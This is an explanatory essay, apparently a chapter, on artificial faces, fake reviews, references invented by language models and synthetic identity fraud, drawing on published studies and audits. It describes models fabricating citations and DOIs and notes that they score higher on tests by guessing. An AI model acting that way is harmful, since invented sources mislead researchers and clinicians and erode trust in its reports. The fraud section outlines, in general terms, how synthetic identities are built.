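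Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, got a very different result from 165 people who judged real photographs and images from another generator, Midjourney. They scored 54%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing. The main reason for the difference is probably that Pavão deliberately chose difficult images. Kim and Kim's portraits were also remakes of particular photographs, so they weren't quite the invented strangers that a fraudster would want. No single figure describes how well people spot artificial faces, because so much depends on the generator and on who picks the pictures. Pavão's selection is probably the better guide to deliberate deception, because a fraudster also picks the pictures and would discard the portrait with the middle tooth.

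AI models have recently overtaken people at telling Kim and Kim's artificial portraits from real photographs. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, tested 19 models, whose accuracy ranged from 58.3% to 92.8%. The best of the models tested in June 2026 only matched young adults. A month later, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-sol reached 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for people in their twenties. Anthropic's claude-fable-5 identified all 132 artificial portraits but also labelled 22.7% of the real photographs as artificial.

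Errors of that kind matter a great deal when most faces are real. If 100 of a site's 1,000 profile pictures were artificial, a detector with claude-fable-5's error rates would flag all 100, but it would also flag about 204 real photographs, so two thirds of the people it flagged would be real. With gpt-5.6-sol's error rates, the detector would miss about 13 artificial pictures but wrongly flag only about 14 real ones. About a quarter of the answers also changed at least once when the researchers changed the four labelled examples they showed each model beforehand.

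A shopper wants to know whether a customer is real, but even a perfect detector could only show whether the customer's portrait was made by AI. A real customer may use an AI-made portrait out of vanity or shyness, and the seller who invented Carol could give her a stranger's holiday photograph.

### More typical than the real thing

Untrained participants in Gray and colleagues' study did worse than chance at telling artificial faces from real ones. A useless cue would have left them at chance, so they must have been relying on a misleading one. Researchers use the term "AI hyperrealism" for the tendency to judge artificial faces real more often than real faces.

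Suppose that 95% of fake reviews now contain a personal story, as do 80% of genuine ones. A story is then slight evidence of a fake. If 90% of all reviews are genuine, finding a story in one lowers the chance that it is genuine to 88.3%. A reader who still accepts reviews because they contain stories will accept 95% of the fakes and only 80% of the genuine reviews.

For faces, the misleading cue may be averageness. Gray and colleagues describe a theory in which the mind places each face in a "face-space", with a dimension for each way faces vary. The average face is in the middle, and distinctive faces are further out. Most people are near the middle on any one dimension, so the photographs used to train a generator contain mostly near-average features, and training reinforces the imbalance. The generated faces then look familiar, and viewers take familiarity as a sign that a face is real.

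Real faces look less typical than artificial ones, even though the average comes from real faces, because a person can be unusual in many ways. Suppose faces vary in 20 independent features and 90% of people are unremarkable in each. Only about 12% of people (0.9 to the power of 20) would be unremarkable in all 20. Nearly everybody has something slightly off, such as a crooked nose or uneven ears, and a generator that favours ordinary values will leave these things out.

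People may judge reviews in a similar way. Jakesch and colleagues found in 2023 that people associate first-person pronouns, contractions and mentions of family with human writers, so a program that uses them often can produce text that readers find "more human than human". Real customers don't try to sound like customers, and some write very little. In Meng and colleagues' sample of Amazon reviews, one in ten was under four words long. A review that reads "Works fine" has none of these features and no personal details, although a person probably wrote it.

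Results with newer pictures have cast doubt on the averageness theory. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (2026), participants judged real faces real more often than artificial ones, and rated the real ones as less distinctive. The artificial faces came from a diffusion model, which makes a picture by gradually removing noise from a random pattern. They included several ethnic groups, whereas earlier research on hyperrealism had used only white faces. The paper also cites evidence that closeness to the average does not reliably predict how real an artificial face looks. Hyperrealism therefore seems to depend on the generator and the set of faces. A fake doesn't need to be hyperrealistic to deceive people, since being judged real as often as the real thing is enough.

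### What fake reviews do to sales

This matters because shoppers use reviews. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) studied private Facebook groups where sellers bought reviews for their Amazon products, a trade that American regulators have since banned. It recorded which products were involved and tracked their ratings, prices and sales rank. Some of these products already had many reviews and high ratings. Average ratings rose briefly after sellers bought reviews.

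Comparing sales before and after a seller buys reviews would prove little, because the seller may also advertise or cut prices in the same week. He et al. avoided this problem by using a sudden, temporary change in Amazon's policy, and found that manipulating ratings had a large causal effect on sales. Many of the reviewers were presumably real people who were paid, so the study is not direct evidence about invented customers. But shoppers can't tell a paid reviewer from an invented one, so they draw the same conclusion from both.

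In *Misinformation and Mistrust*, Gandhi, Hollenbeck and Li (2025) estimated who is harmed by fake reviews on Amazon. They modelled demand from shoppers who judge quality from reviews and from how far they trust them, then simulated different policies. Fake reviews left consumers worse off, moved sales from honest sellers to dishonest ones and eventually hurt the platform. Most of the consumers' loss came from believing the fake reviews and buying worse products.

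Mistrust also causes mistakes, because shoppers who doubt all reviews pass over products that deserve their ratings. In the model, though, sellers who can no longer rely on their ratings compete harder on price, which largely makes up for consumers' loss. Honest sellers get no such compensation and have to cut prices because shoppers no longer believe accurate praise. The platform may have little incentive to fix this, since according to UCLA Anderson Review, the model implies that a platform would earn most by persuading the public that it polices fakes strictly while blocking only enough of them to be believed.

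### The cost to honest reviewers

Honest reviewers lose influence even when nobody uses their names or copies their words. Knapp (2026), in *Fake reviews and naive consumers*, gives a formula for how a shopper who knows about fakes should read a review:

expected quality = P(fake) × average quality + P(genuine) × quality claimed in the review

Suppose the average product deserves 50 out of 100 and an honest reviewer gives an excellent one 90. If the review has a 10% chance of being fake, a shopper should expect a quality of 86, and at 30% the shopper should expect 78. A naive shopper, who takes every review at face value, expects 90 in both cases.

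In Knapp's model, whoever writes the fake reviews has to persuade both naive and wary shoppers. If every fake gave full marks, the wary shoppers would stop believing full marks, so the writer spreads the fakes over a range of scores, where they blend in with genuine reviews. A campaign to warn the public leads the writer to spread them over a wider range. The remaining naive shoppers benefit, because the fakes they believe are less exaggerated. But shoppers who were already wary are worse off, because fakes are now mixed in with more of the genuine reviews.

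Knapp then considers honest reviewers who want shoppers to choose well and who think about how readers will interpret their reviews. When a product is very good, such a reviewer does best by understating its quality, because a slightly less enthusiastic review is less likely to be mistaken for a fake. This is a theoretical result, and few reviewers can have worked it out. But Meng and colleagues' participants did show the suspicion that Knapp's reviewers try to avoid. They were most likely to reject genuine reviews that gave the highest ratings.

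## How language models invent references, and how many reach print

Researchers estimate that well over 100,000 invented references entered scientific papers in 2025. These should be easy to catch, since a reader who doubts a reference can usually search for the article in under a minute, whereas a shopper has no way to look up Carol Whitford. Often the author didn't mean to deceive anyone, but asked a language model for sources and copied the answer without checking it.

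### How a model writes a reference

Suppose the doctor who heard about the Harlow trial asks a language model for a published trial of the same drug. The model builds a reference, like any other text, by repeatedly adding a likely next piece, roughly as follows:

1. The first piece is probably a surname that often appears in reference lists about such drugs.
2. The surname makes certain initials and co-authors more likely.
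3. The title names the drug and the illness, and may end with "a randomised controlled trial", as many such titles do.
4. The title makes a medical journal more likely than a geological one.
5. The year fits the drug's history, the volume number fits the journal and the year, and the last page number is a little higher than the first.

Each part of the reference is likely given the other parts, but the model never looks up the article, so nothing ensures that the finished reference matches a real work.

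An author, title, journal and year combined at random seldom match a real article, even if each is real. Suppose 200 authors in a small field have each written ten papers, spread over 20 journals and ten years. There are then 2,000 papers but 80 million ways to combine an author, a title, a journal and a year, so only one combination in 40,000 is a real paper. A model does far better than chance when its training text contained the same reference many times, because each part then strongly predicts the next and the model reproduces the whole. For a paper that hardly anyone cites, the parts predict each other only loosely, so the model may attach one researcher's name to a title that resembles another's. Real and invented references have the same form, so the doctor can't tell from the form which kind she has.

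*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Three chatbots, none of which searched the web, were asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each gave a different title, university and year (2002, 2005 and 2007). The titles, such as "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning", would all suit a computer scientist in Kalai's field, but none was correct, and the dissertation dates from 2001.

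Models produce identifying numbers in the same way. Many articles have a DOI, a string of characters that leads to the article's permanent record online. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, had OpenAI's GPT-4o write literature reviews on three mental disorders and checked all 176 citations. The model had invented 35 of them and supplied DOIs for 33 of those. Twelve of the DOIs didn't work, and the other 21 led to real articles on unrelated subjects, so a reader who only checked that the link opened would have been reassured. Models invent court cases in much the same way, and lawyers have submitted such cases to judges.

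### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and colleagues partly answer how often to expect invented references, with a proof about base models. These models have been through only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which they learn to predict a large body of text. The proof shows that a base model that fits its text well will make errors even if every statement in the text is true.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, explains which errors to expect. A model that has processed enough text rarely misspells a word, because spelling follows consistent patterns, but it can only guess a pet's birthday if it never came across the date.

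Suppose a training text contains 100 million statements of people's birthdays. Of these, 80 million are about well-known people whose birthdays appear many times, and 20 million are about people whose birthdays appear exactly once, perhaps in an obituary. Kalai and colleagues call this second share, here 20%, the singleton rate.

If we remove one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that it was the only one about that person and that the rest of the text gives no clue to the date. By the same reasoning, which goes back to Alan Turing, about 20% of any further birthday statements would be about people whose birthdays the text never gave. A base model that imitates the text will state birthdays for these people just as it does for Einstein, with a one in 365 chance of being right. So roughly 20% of the birthdays it gives will be wrong.

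The exact theorem subtracts some allowances from the singleton rate:

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here s is the singleton rate, E is the number of wrong answers to each question (364 for a birthday) and N is the number of training statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration, the gap between how often the model gives answers to which it assigns more than a certain probability and how often the training text gives the same answers. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because reducing it improves the model's fit to the text. In the example, the floor is 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − δ, or about 18% minus δ, and it holds with a probability of at least 99%.

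A model could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know" when asked about any obscure person. It would then no longer match its training text, so δ would be large and the theorem would permit an error rate of zero. Developers can train a model to do this after pretraining, though Kalai and colleagues argue that models score higher on the usual tests by guessing.

The argument applies less well to references than to birthdays. Kalai and Santosh Vempala gave nonexistent article titles as an example of the problem when they first made the argument, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). But an article with many citations appears in the training text many times, so the singleton rate sets no lower limit on errors about well-known work. Someone who asks for a source on depression will also accept any relevant article, so a model could avoid errors by citing only famous ones.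 The argument applies best to narrow subjects, where most of the relevant articles appear in the training text once or not at all.

Linardon and colleagues' results fit this reading. GPT-4o invented 6% of its citations on major depressive disorder, a heavily researched subject, but 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, two less familiar subjects. This was a small test of a single model that is now old, so the difference between the subjects is more informative than the percentages.

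### Estimating the total

Laboratory tests show what a model produces, but authors may catch invented references before they publish. Researchers have to search published papers to find out how many reach readers. A reference that matches no record may still be genuine, because authors misspelled titles and cited obscure reports long before ChatGPT.

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by measuring how the share of unmatched references changed over time. Suppose 1% of references matched nothing before 2023 and 1.3% match nothing now. The old 1% is the normal rate of mistakes and failed searches, and the extra 0.3% is the estimated share of hallucinated references.

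They searched two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers dating from 2020 to 2025, and matched 95.1% of them. They then used a language model to set aside items that weren't academic works and to repair titles that their software had extracted badly, which left 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar, where they accepted a title if several papers had cited it, even if the search found no record of the work itself. An invented article that several papers have cited can therefore pass as real, which makes the estimate more conservative.

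The unmatched share was fairly stable until late 2022, then rose in all four archives that Zhao and colleagues studied. Three of these hold preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds articles from biomedical journals. The researchers checked a random 10% of its papers, but the monthly figure below is for the whole archive.

| Archive | Main subjects | References checked | Estimated share hallucinated, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
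|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives received about 147,000 hallucinated references in 2025. The size of the rise is hard to explain without language models. arXiv subfields whose abstracts showed more signs of AI writing also had more unmatched references (a correlation of 0.44), and the same was true of individual papers.

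Most of the rise came from papers with mostly sound reference lists, typically containing one or two inventions, rather than from a few people turning out worthless papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1. The sound references make the invented ones harder to notice, much as Loftus's students more readily remembered a nonexistent woman when the carriage she was supposedly pushing was real.

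Affected papers tended to have less experienced authors. On arXiv, their last-named authors had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparable papers. By 2025 the gap in output had closed. Zhao and colleagues suggest that language models help inexperienced or careless researchers write many more papers. Such researchers are also less likely to know a field well enough to spot a title that doesn't belong to it.

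### What screening catches

Moderators look at each submission before it appears on arXiv. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that moderators had rejected, and found that the share of hallucinated references in them had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. But moderators accept most submissions and don't set out to audit reference lists. An estimated 78.8% of the nonexistent references passed moderation.

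Journal editors and reviewers read papers more closely, but they removed few of the invented references that reached them. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions in PubMed Central, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references were still there. This figure covers only papers that journals accepted, so it doesn't measure how often editors and reviewers kept out papers with invented references. Rates were clearly lower in the most influential tenth of journals and higher in the least influential tenth, but they didn't vary consistently with influence among the rest.

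Reviewers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, did no better. GPTZero, which makes AI detection software, scanned 4,841 papers accepted by the 2025 conference. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that GPTZero's staff confirmed 100 probable hallucinated references in 53 of them. Three to five experts had reviewed each paper. Reviewers are expected to judge the argument and the experiments, and they have little reason to check a familiar-looking reference to a paper they haven't read.

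### Confirming individual references

In *The Lancet* in May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues instead tried to establish, one reference at a time, that the cited work did not exist. They started with the 125.6 million references in 2.47 million papers from PubMed Central's open-access collection, dating from January 2023 to 18 February 2026. According to HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026), they kept only the 97.1 million references with a PubMed ID, a number that identifies an article in the main index of biomedical research, and excluded the other 23%. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, say instead that either a PubMed ID or a DOI was enough.

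The team's software compared each reference with the record its identifier led to. When the two did not match, it searched for the title in four databases, and a language model helped to separate invented references from harmless differences such as abbreviated titles. A reference counted as fabricated only if its title appeared in none of the four databases. Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* reports 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers.

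| Period | Papers with at least one fabricated reference |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 in 2,828 |
| 2025 | 1 in 458 |
| First seven weeks of 2026 | 1 in 277 |

About 91% of the affected papers had only one or two fabricated references, but one urology paper had 18 of the 30 the team checked. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* describes those 18 as closely matched to the paper's narrow surgical subject. Review articles, which summarise earlier research and often inform treatment guidelines, had a fabrication rate 57% higher than other papers.

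Topaz's team thinks some cases may come from paper mills, businesses that produce fake research papers for sale, rather than from careless authors using chatbots. Two authors appeared on eleven papers in the same surgical journal. Those papers contained 15 fabricated references in total, on subjects that included gene-editing diagnostics and gut bacteria.

ChatGPT came out in late 2022, but both audits found the sharpest rise from mid-2024. Topaz's team points out that a paper typically takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. That accounts for less than half of the delay, and it can't explain the same pattern on arXiv, where preprints appear without waiting for peer review. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise had more to do with newer AI research assistants, which find and format references. This seems more likely, though neither audit tested it.

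### Why one count is so much larger

Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone is about twice the number of fabricated references that Topaz's team confirmed in more than three years. Zhao's team estimated a rate of 27 in every 10,000 references, about twenty times the rate in Topaz's data. Topaz's team found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025 and checked about 39 references per paper, or roughly 1.3 fabricated references in every 10,000.

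The main reason is that the two teams measured different things. Zhao and colleagues estimated a statistical excess, so they can't say which of the unmatched references are invented, just as a health agency can estimate how many extra people died in a heatwave without knowing which deaths the heat caused. Topaz's team counted only cases it could confirm individually, and leaving out doubtful references lowered its total.

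Requiring an identifier probably excluded many invented references before the checking began. A reader commenting on Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* argued that authors seldom supply PubMed IDs. Publishers and archives usually add them later by matching each reference against the index. An invented article has no entry to match, so it will normally get an ID only through a faulty match. If nearly all the hallucinated references in Zhao and colleagues' estimate were among the 23% that Topaz's team set aside, about 1.2% of that group would be inventions. That is below the rate Zhao's team found on SSRN, so both audits could be right.

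But Zhao and colleagues' figure could also be too high. Their method corrects for errors that stay constant, such as software that always mangles the same kind of title, but not for other changes since 2022 that have made real works harder to match. If authors now cite more reports that the databases haven't indexed, for example, the method would count the extra failures as hallucinations. However, Zhao and colleagues report that several checks gave similar results, and their lenient matching lowers the figure.

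Because invented references are rare, small flaws in method can greatly distort estimates of how common they are. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of AI survey papers were fabricated. The corrected version, which took the references from the papers' source files, put the rate in 50 surveys at about 0.14%. Nearly all of the original figure came from errors in extracting and classifying references.

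Smaller audits with manual checks support the upward trend, though they don't confirm any particular total. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with a hallucinated reference, half of them from the most recent conference. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, found that confirmed hallucinations at the field's main American conference rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

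Topaz's total is best read as a minimum for the papers his team covered, and Zhao and colleagues' total as a rough estimate of the scale of the problem.

### Invented papers by real authors

Hallucinated references can name real researchers. On arXiv, Zhao and colleagues were able to match the names in such references to real researchers 22.2% less often than the names in ordinary references, so some of the names are probably invented. The real researchers tended to be prominent, with 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than those named in comparable real references. There was also weaker evidence that they were more likely to be men.

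This is to be expected from the way models write references. A surname that appears in many reference lists is a likely next word in a new one, whether or not that person wrote on the subject. *Testing Our Foundations* gives an example in which the title and conference were real, but the listed authors were all well-known scholars who had not written the paper and had published nothing together that year.

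Some of these researchers find out about the false citations. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) reports that the editor of *Disability Studies Quarterly* emailed the scholar Sarah Richardson about a hallucinated citation involving her work. Her position is much like Ellen Marsh's. A nonexistent paper credited to an invented scholar is more like Carol Whitford's review.

Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in the affected papers also favoured productive and highly cited authors, compared with the references in similar papers without hallucinations. If a language model suggested many of these references, its bias towards familiar names is also shifting credit among real researchers, and searching for nonexistent titles would not reveal this.

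### Whether the reference matters

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, told Retraction Watch that Topaz's audit was "simplistic" because it treated all fabricated references alike. A paper on insulin might cite a nonexistent article for the claim that diabetes is common, and removing the citation would not change anyone's conclusions. But if the paper recommends a dose because of a trial that never took place, the invented reference serves as data, and a patient could be harmed. Hosseini and David Resnik, of the US National Institutes of Health, had drawn this distinction in an article published in March.

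The objection is a good one, and it also applies to Zhao and colleagues' estimate. Both audits show how many inventions passed for real, which is the measure used in the plausibility test. The reliance test depends on how many people acted on them, and neither audit measured that.

Topaz partly agrees. He told Retraction Watch that journals should retract a paper if the fabricated references are central to its conclusions, but that a correction may be enough if one or two are incidental. He thought many were honest mistakes by authors who hadn't checked what an AI tool gave them. His comments don't establish how many of the 4,046 references were central. His team has some evidence of reliance on the fabricated works, since other papers already cite some of them and some appear in systematic reviews that inform medical care.

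Even an incidental invented reference is a reason to check the rest of the paper more carefully. Nobody can have read an article that doesn't exist, so the author cited at least one source unread and may have done the same with others. The paper's results could still be correct.

Hosseini also considers invented references a smaller problem than AI-generated citations that are inaccurate, biased or incomplete. Zhao and colleagues similarly believe that citing real articles for claims they don't support is more common than inventing references, and much harder to detect. A search for the title will find the article, so the reader has to compare it with the claim.

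### Sanctions

Archives and conferences have begun to punish authors for submitting invented references. According to The Decoder, arXiv now threatens a one-year ban for authors who leave unchecked AI output in a manuscript, including hallucinated sources. Jones (2026) reports in *How can research platforms deal with the 'slop' deluge?* that arXiv has also decided to cap the number of papers each person can submit. The cap is aimed at low-quality AI papers in general, but it also limits how many invented references one author can add. At ACL 2026, a leading conference on language technology, final checks found citations to nonexistent works in more than 100 accepted papers. Badalova and Mayr cite a statement from the organisers on desk-rejecting such papers, which means rejecting them without sending them to reviewers.

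Journals have been more lenient. A spokesperson for Taylor & Francis told Retraction Watch that the publisher returns a manuscript to its authors if it contains doubtful references. It usually rejects the manuscript only if those references make up more than a small proportion of the list or seriously damage the paper as a whole. The publisher PLOS was exploring ways to screen references across all its journals. Its head of publication ethics, Renee Hoch, said it does not automatically treat a fabricated reference as misconduct, because misconduct involves intent and is for the author's institution to judge.

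PLOS is applying something close to the intent test to the author, which is reasonable when someone's career is at stake. The test is less useful for deciding what to do about the paper, since the reference misleads readers whether or not the author meant it to. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of major medical journals, separate the two questions in a commentary published with Topaz's audit. They argue that authors are responsible for everything in a paper and that journals should retract any paper with a hallucinated reference, partly to make other authors check theirs. Retracting a paper over one incidental invention would withdraw sound results along with the bad reference, so Topaz's and Resnik's case-by-case approach seems fairer.

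Publishers had seldom done either. When Topaz's team did its audit in February 2026, 98.4% of the affected papers had received no correction, retraction or other publisher action. Newer models may invent fewer references, and Retraction Watch's *Weekend reads* (2026) carried the headline "Hallucinated references may be a thing of the past" in late November. But better models won't remove the invented references already in print, as Topaz pointed out in May.

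## How an invented person or thing acquires a record

An invented reference becomes harder to expose once it is in print, because the next author can copy it from a published paper. Other papers already cite some of the nonexistent articles that Topaz's team found. The same thing can happen with any record people use to decide what exists, because once someone enters an invention, others take the entry as evidence that it is real. Some fraudsters exploit this by borrowing money in the names of people who don't exist.

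### Synthetic identity fraud

Suppose someone applies for a credit card in the name of Carol Whitford, the invented reviewer. The lender asks a credit bureau, a company that keeps records of people's borrowing, for her record. The bureau has none, so the lender rejects the application. But the enquiry leads the bureau to open a file on Carol, and the next lender who asks will find it.

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud Defined* describes the crime as combining personal details to "fabricate a person or entity" and using the result to commit a dishonest act for personal or financial gain. Twelve fraud experts drew up this definition for the US central bank in 2020 and 2021. A name, a date of birth and a Social Security number (which American lenders use to identify people) are usually enough together to identify one person. An address or a phone number can't establish an identity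 but makes it more convincing. A fraudster might make up Carol's name and birthday but give her a real child's Social Security number, and that child could have trouble with lenders years later.

The definition requires a dishonest act but not an unpaid debt, so it includes people who invent an identity to get a job, a flat or a bank account and intend to pay everything they owe.

The Federal Reserve's *Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019) describes how a fraud against lenders usually unfolds:

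1. The fraudster assembles an identity from stolen or invented details.
2. The fraudster applies for credit. The lender usually refuses, but the bureau creates a file.
3. A lender eventually grants some credit. The fraudster uses it and repays it for months or years, and lenders offer more.
4. The fraudster borrows as much as possible and disappears.

A credit application in Carol's name presupposes that she exists, just as the sales representative's sentence presupposed that the Harlow trial existed, and the bureau adds her to its records without anyone asking whether she does. There is a good reason for this procedure, because every honest borrower also starts without a file. But the Federal Reserve notes that the new file becomes the identity's "proof" of existence. In *Synthetic identity fraud*, an interview from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, the payments fraud expert Mike Timoney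 describes the first credit card as "a proof of life".

Inventions can also support one another. In 2013 the US Department of Justice charged 18 people over a scheme that used more than 7,000 synthetic identities to obtain more than 25,000 credit cards. The ring set up 80 sham companies and used them to send credit bureaus favourable information about the invented customers. It stole more than $200 million before investigators uncovered it.

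### A good payment history

Lenders trust people who have repaid their debts because someone who is careless with money, or short of it, will probably miss a payment before long. A real person also has a reason not to default, because they have to live with the bad record. The fraudster pays Carol's bills on time so that lenders will let her borrow more, and can abandon her afterwards.

Suppose a lender takes on 1,000 new customers. After a year, it raises the credit limit of everyone who has always paid on time.

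| | New customers | Always paid on time |
|---|---|---|
| Real and reliable | 900 | 810 (90%) |
| Real but unreliable | 80 | 20 (25%) |
| Invented | 20 | 19 (95%) |
| Total | 1,000 | 849 |

The year of waiting works well against unreliable customers, whose share falls from 8% to 2.4%, but the share of invented customers rises slightly, from 2% to 2.2%. If the lender now raises the limit from $1,000 to $10,000, the fraudsters can take $190,000, compared with $20,000 at the start.

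These numbers are made up, but fraud industry figures show a similar pattern. FiVerity (2021), a company that sells fraud detection, reported that the typical synthetic account had a credit score of 742, compared with an average of 698 for all consumers. Fraudsters spent up to 18 months building credit, paying on time throughout. An invented borrower can look more creditworthy than most real ones, much as some generated faces look more typical than photographs of real people.

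According to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), lenders write off fewer than 30% of the accounts they suspect of being synthetic. For now, the rest behave like normal customers' accounts. The same paper cites an estimate that models built to catch ordinary identity theft failed to flag 85% to 95% of likely synthetic applicants. An ordinary identity thief has to spend quickly, before the victim notices a strange charge, but only the fraudster checks Carol's statements.

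Sometimes a credit history looks good because somebody has removed the bad parts. Borrowers can dispute a debt by reporting identity theft, and fraudsters file false reports to do this. The credit bureau TransUnion's *The New Plan to Combat Synthetic Identity Fraud* compares accounts that people opened after getting a written-off debt removed from their file with similar accounts. Lenders soon had to write off 12.5% of the first group and 3.7% of the second. Some of the disputes must have been genuine, so the figures don't show how many of the borrowers were invented, but a clean file is weaker evidence if the borrower has had debts removed from it.

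### What generative AI changes

Generative AI makes it easier to assemble an identity and support it with evidence. The Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats* describes software that turns one set of stolen details into many identities, produces realistic bank statements and birth certificates, and adjusts later applications when lenders reject earlier ones. The software can also generate video of an applicant answering unexpected questions.

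Some old warning signs have stopped working as a result. Timoney says synthetic identities typically had no parents on record, so their absence was a good reason for suspicion. Fraudsters learned this and began to supply parents. The Boston Fed's *Gen AI is ramping up the threat of synthetic identity fraud* (2025) lists records of synthetic parents among the things AI can now create.

The age of a record is harder to fake. A real customer may have had the same email address for 20 years and the same phone number for 15, while an invented one may have acquired both last week. A model can write a birth certificate in seconds, but it can't create an email account that is already 20 years old. Lenders can use AI to look for a long history, though they risk turning away real people. The Federal Reserve's paper on detection warns that immigrants, and people who have recently left poverty or prison,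 may have short credit histories too.

The evidence on how much AI has increased this fraud is thin. In a survey the research firm Datos Insights conducted with Mitek, which sells identity verification, 40% of financial institutions reported more attacks connected with AI. But attackers don't usually reveal what tools they used, so some of these answers must be guesses. Timoney expects AI to increase fraud in general but says he is "not overly concerned" that synthetic identities will get out of control. He also points out that large-scale fraud can be conspicuous. If a bank that normally gets 300 online applications a week suddenly gets 3,000, its staff will know something is wrong.

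### Estimates of the losses

Published estimates of the money lost to synthetic identities differ by a factor of about twelve. Datos Insights and Mitek put US losses on unsecured credit (credit cards, personal loans and other lending without collateral) at about $2.94 billion in 2025. The Boston Fed cites an estimate from FiVerity that losses passed $35 billion in 2023.

Datos Insights counts only one kind of loss. Mitek's announcement describes it as part of the total cost, because fraudsters also use invented customers to open deposit accounts, pass bad cheques and move stolen money. FiVerity's figure appears to cover much more. The company's public description of the *2024 Identity Fraud Report* (2024) doesn't explain the calculation. But for an earlier figure of $20 billion in 2020, the company said it had used data on confirmed synthetic identities from its network of financial institutions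 to estimate the effect on the whole US payments system.

The difference in years hardly matters, because Datos Insights puts losses for 2020 at $1.8 billion, and FiVerity's estimate was already eleven times as large. Anyone who compared the two headline figures might conclude that losses had collapsed since 2023, though both firms report growth.

Two other sources add to the confusion. Auriemma Group, a consultancy, put lenders' costs at $6 billion in 2016. TransUnion's *H1 2025 Omnichannel Fraud Report* (2025) gave a record $3.3 billion, but this figure measures exposure, the credit lenders have at risk at a given moment, rather than their losses over a year.

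| Source | Period | What it counts | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auriemma Group | 2016 | Costs to US lenders, excluding store cards and auto lenders | $6 billion |
| FiVerity | 2020 | Losses across the US payments system | $20 billion |
| FiVerity | 2023 | Total losses, exact scope unclear | Over $35 billion |
| Datos Insights | 2020 | Losses on US unsecured credit | $1.8 billion |
| Datos Insights | 2025 | Losses on US unsecured credit | $2.94 billion |
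| TransUnion | End of 2024 | US lenders' exposure on auto loans, bank and store cards, and unsecured personal loans | $3.3 billion |
| TransUnion | End of June 2026 | US lenders' exposure | $2.4 billion |

TransUnion's exposure figure fell over a period when Datos Insights projected rising losses, but both could be right. When a fraudster disappears and the lender writes off the debt, the money moves from exposure to losses. TransUnion's *H1 2026 Fraud Trends Report* (2026) warns that the true exposure may be larger, because its figure covers only some types of credit.

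Differences in scope don't fully explain why the estimates vary. Auriemma's figure for 2016 is more than three times Datos Insights' figure for 2020, even though Auriemma left out several types of lender. The firms probably also disagree about which unpaid debts belong to invented people. When Carol stops paying, the lender's collectors can't find her, but they often can't find real debtors either. Investigating may cost more than it recovers, so the lender records an ordinary bad debt. The Federal Reserve's *Miscategorization of Synthetic Identity Fraud* says that many experts thought even FiVerity's $20 billion estimate was too low because lenders misclassify these losses.

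The estimate depends heavily on the share of credit losses attributed to synthetic identities. Auriemma attributed up to 20%, which implies total credit losses of around $30 billion. With a share of 6%, its estimate would have been $1.8 billion, the figure Datos Insights gives for 2020.

FiVerity, Mitek and TransUnion all sell fraud protection, so they benefit when lenders worry about fraud. The Datos Insights figure is the better guide to what lenders lose on cards and unsecured loans, because it at least has a defined scope. FiVerity's $35 billion is a rough guess at the total cost.

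### An article that nobody wrote

Inventions can acquire records without any fraud. The scientific publisher Elsevier made up an article called "The art of writing a scientific article", by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton, to show authors how to format a reference. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired statistics professor, noticed the reference in a journal's instructions because he had once had a colleague called Van de Geer. He looked for the article and found that neither it nor the journal named in the reference existed. But Web of Science, a database that tracks which papers cite which, listed 398 papers that cited the article (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017, *The mystery of the phantom reference*).

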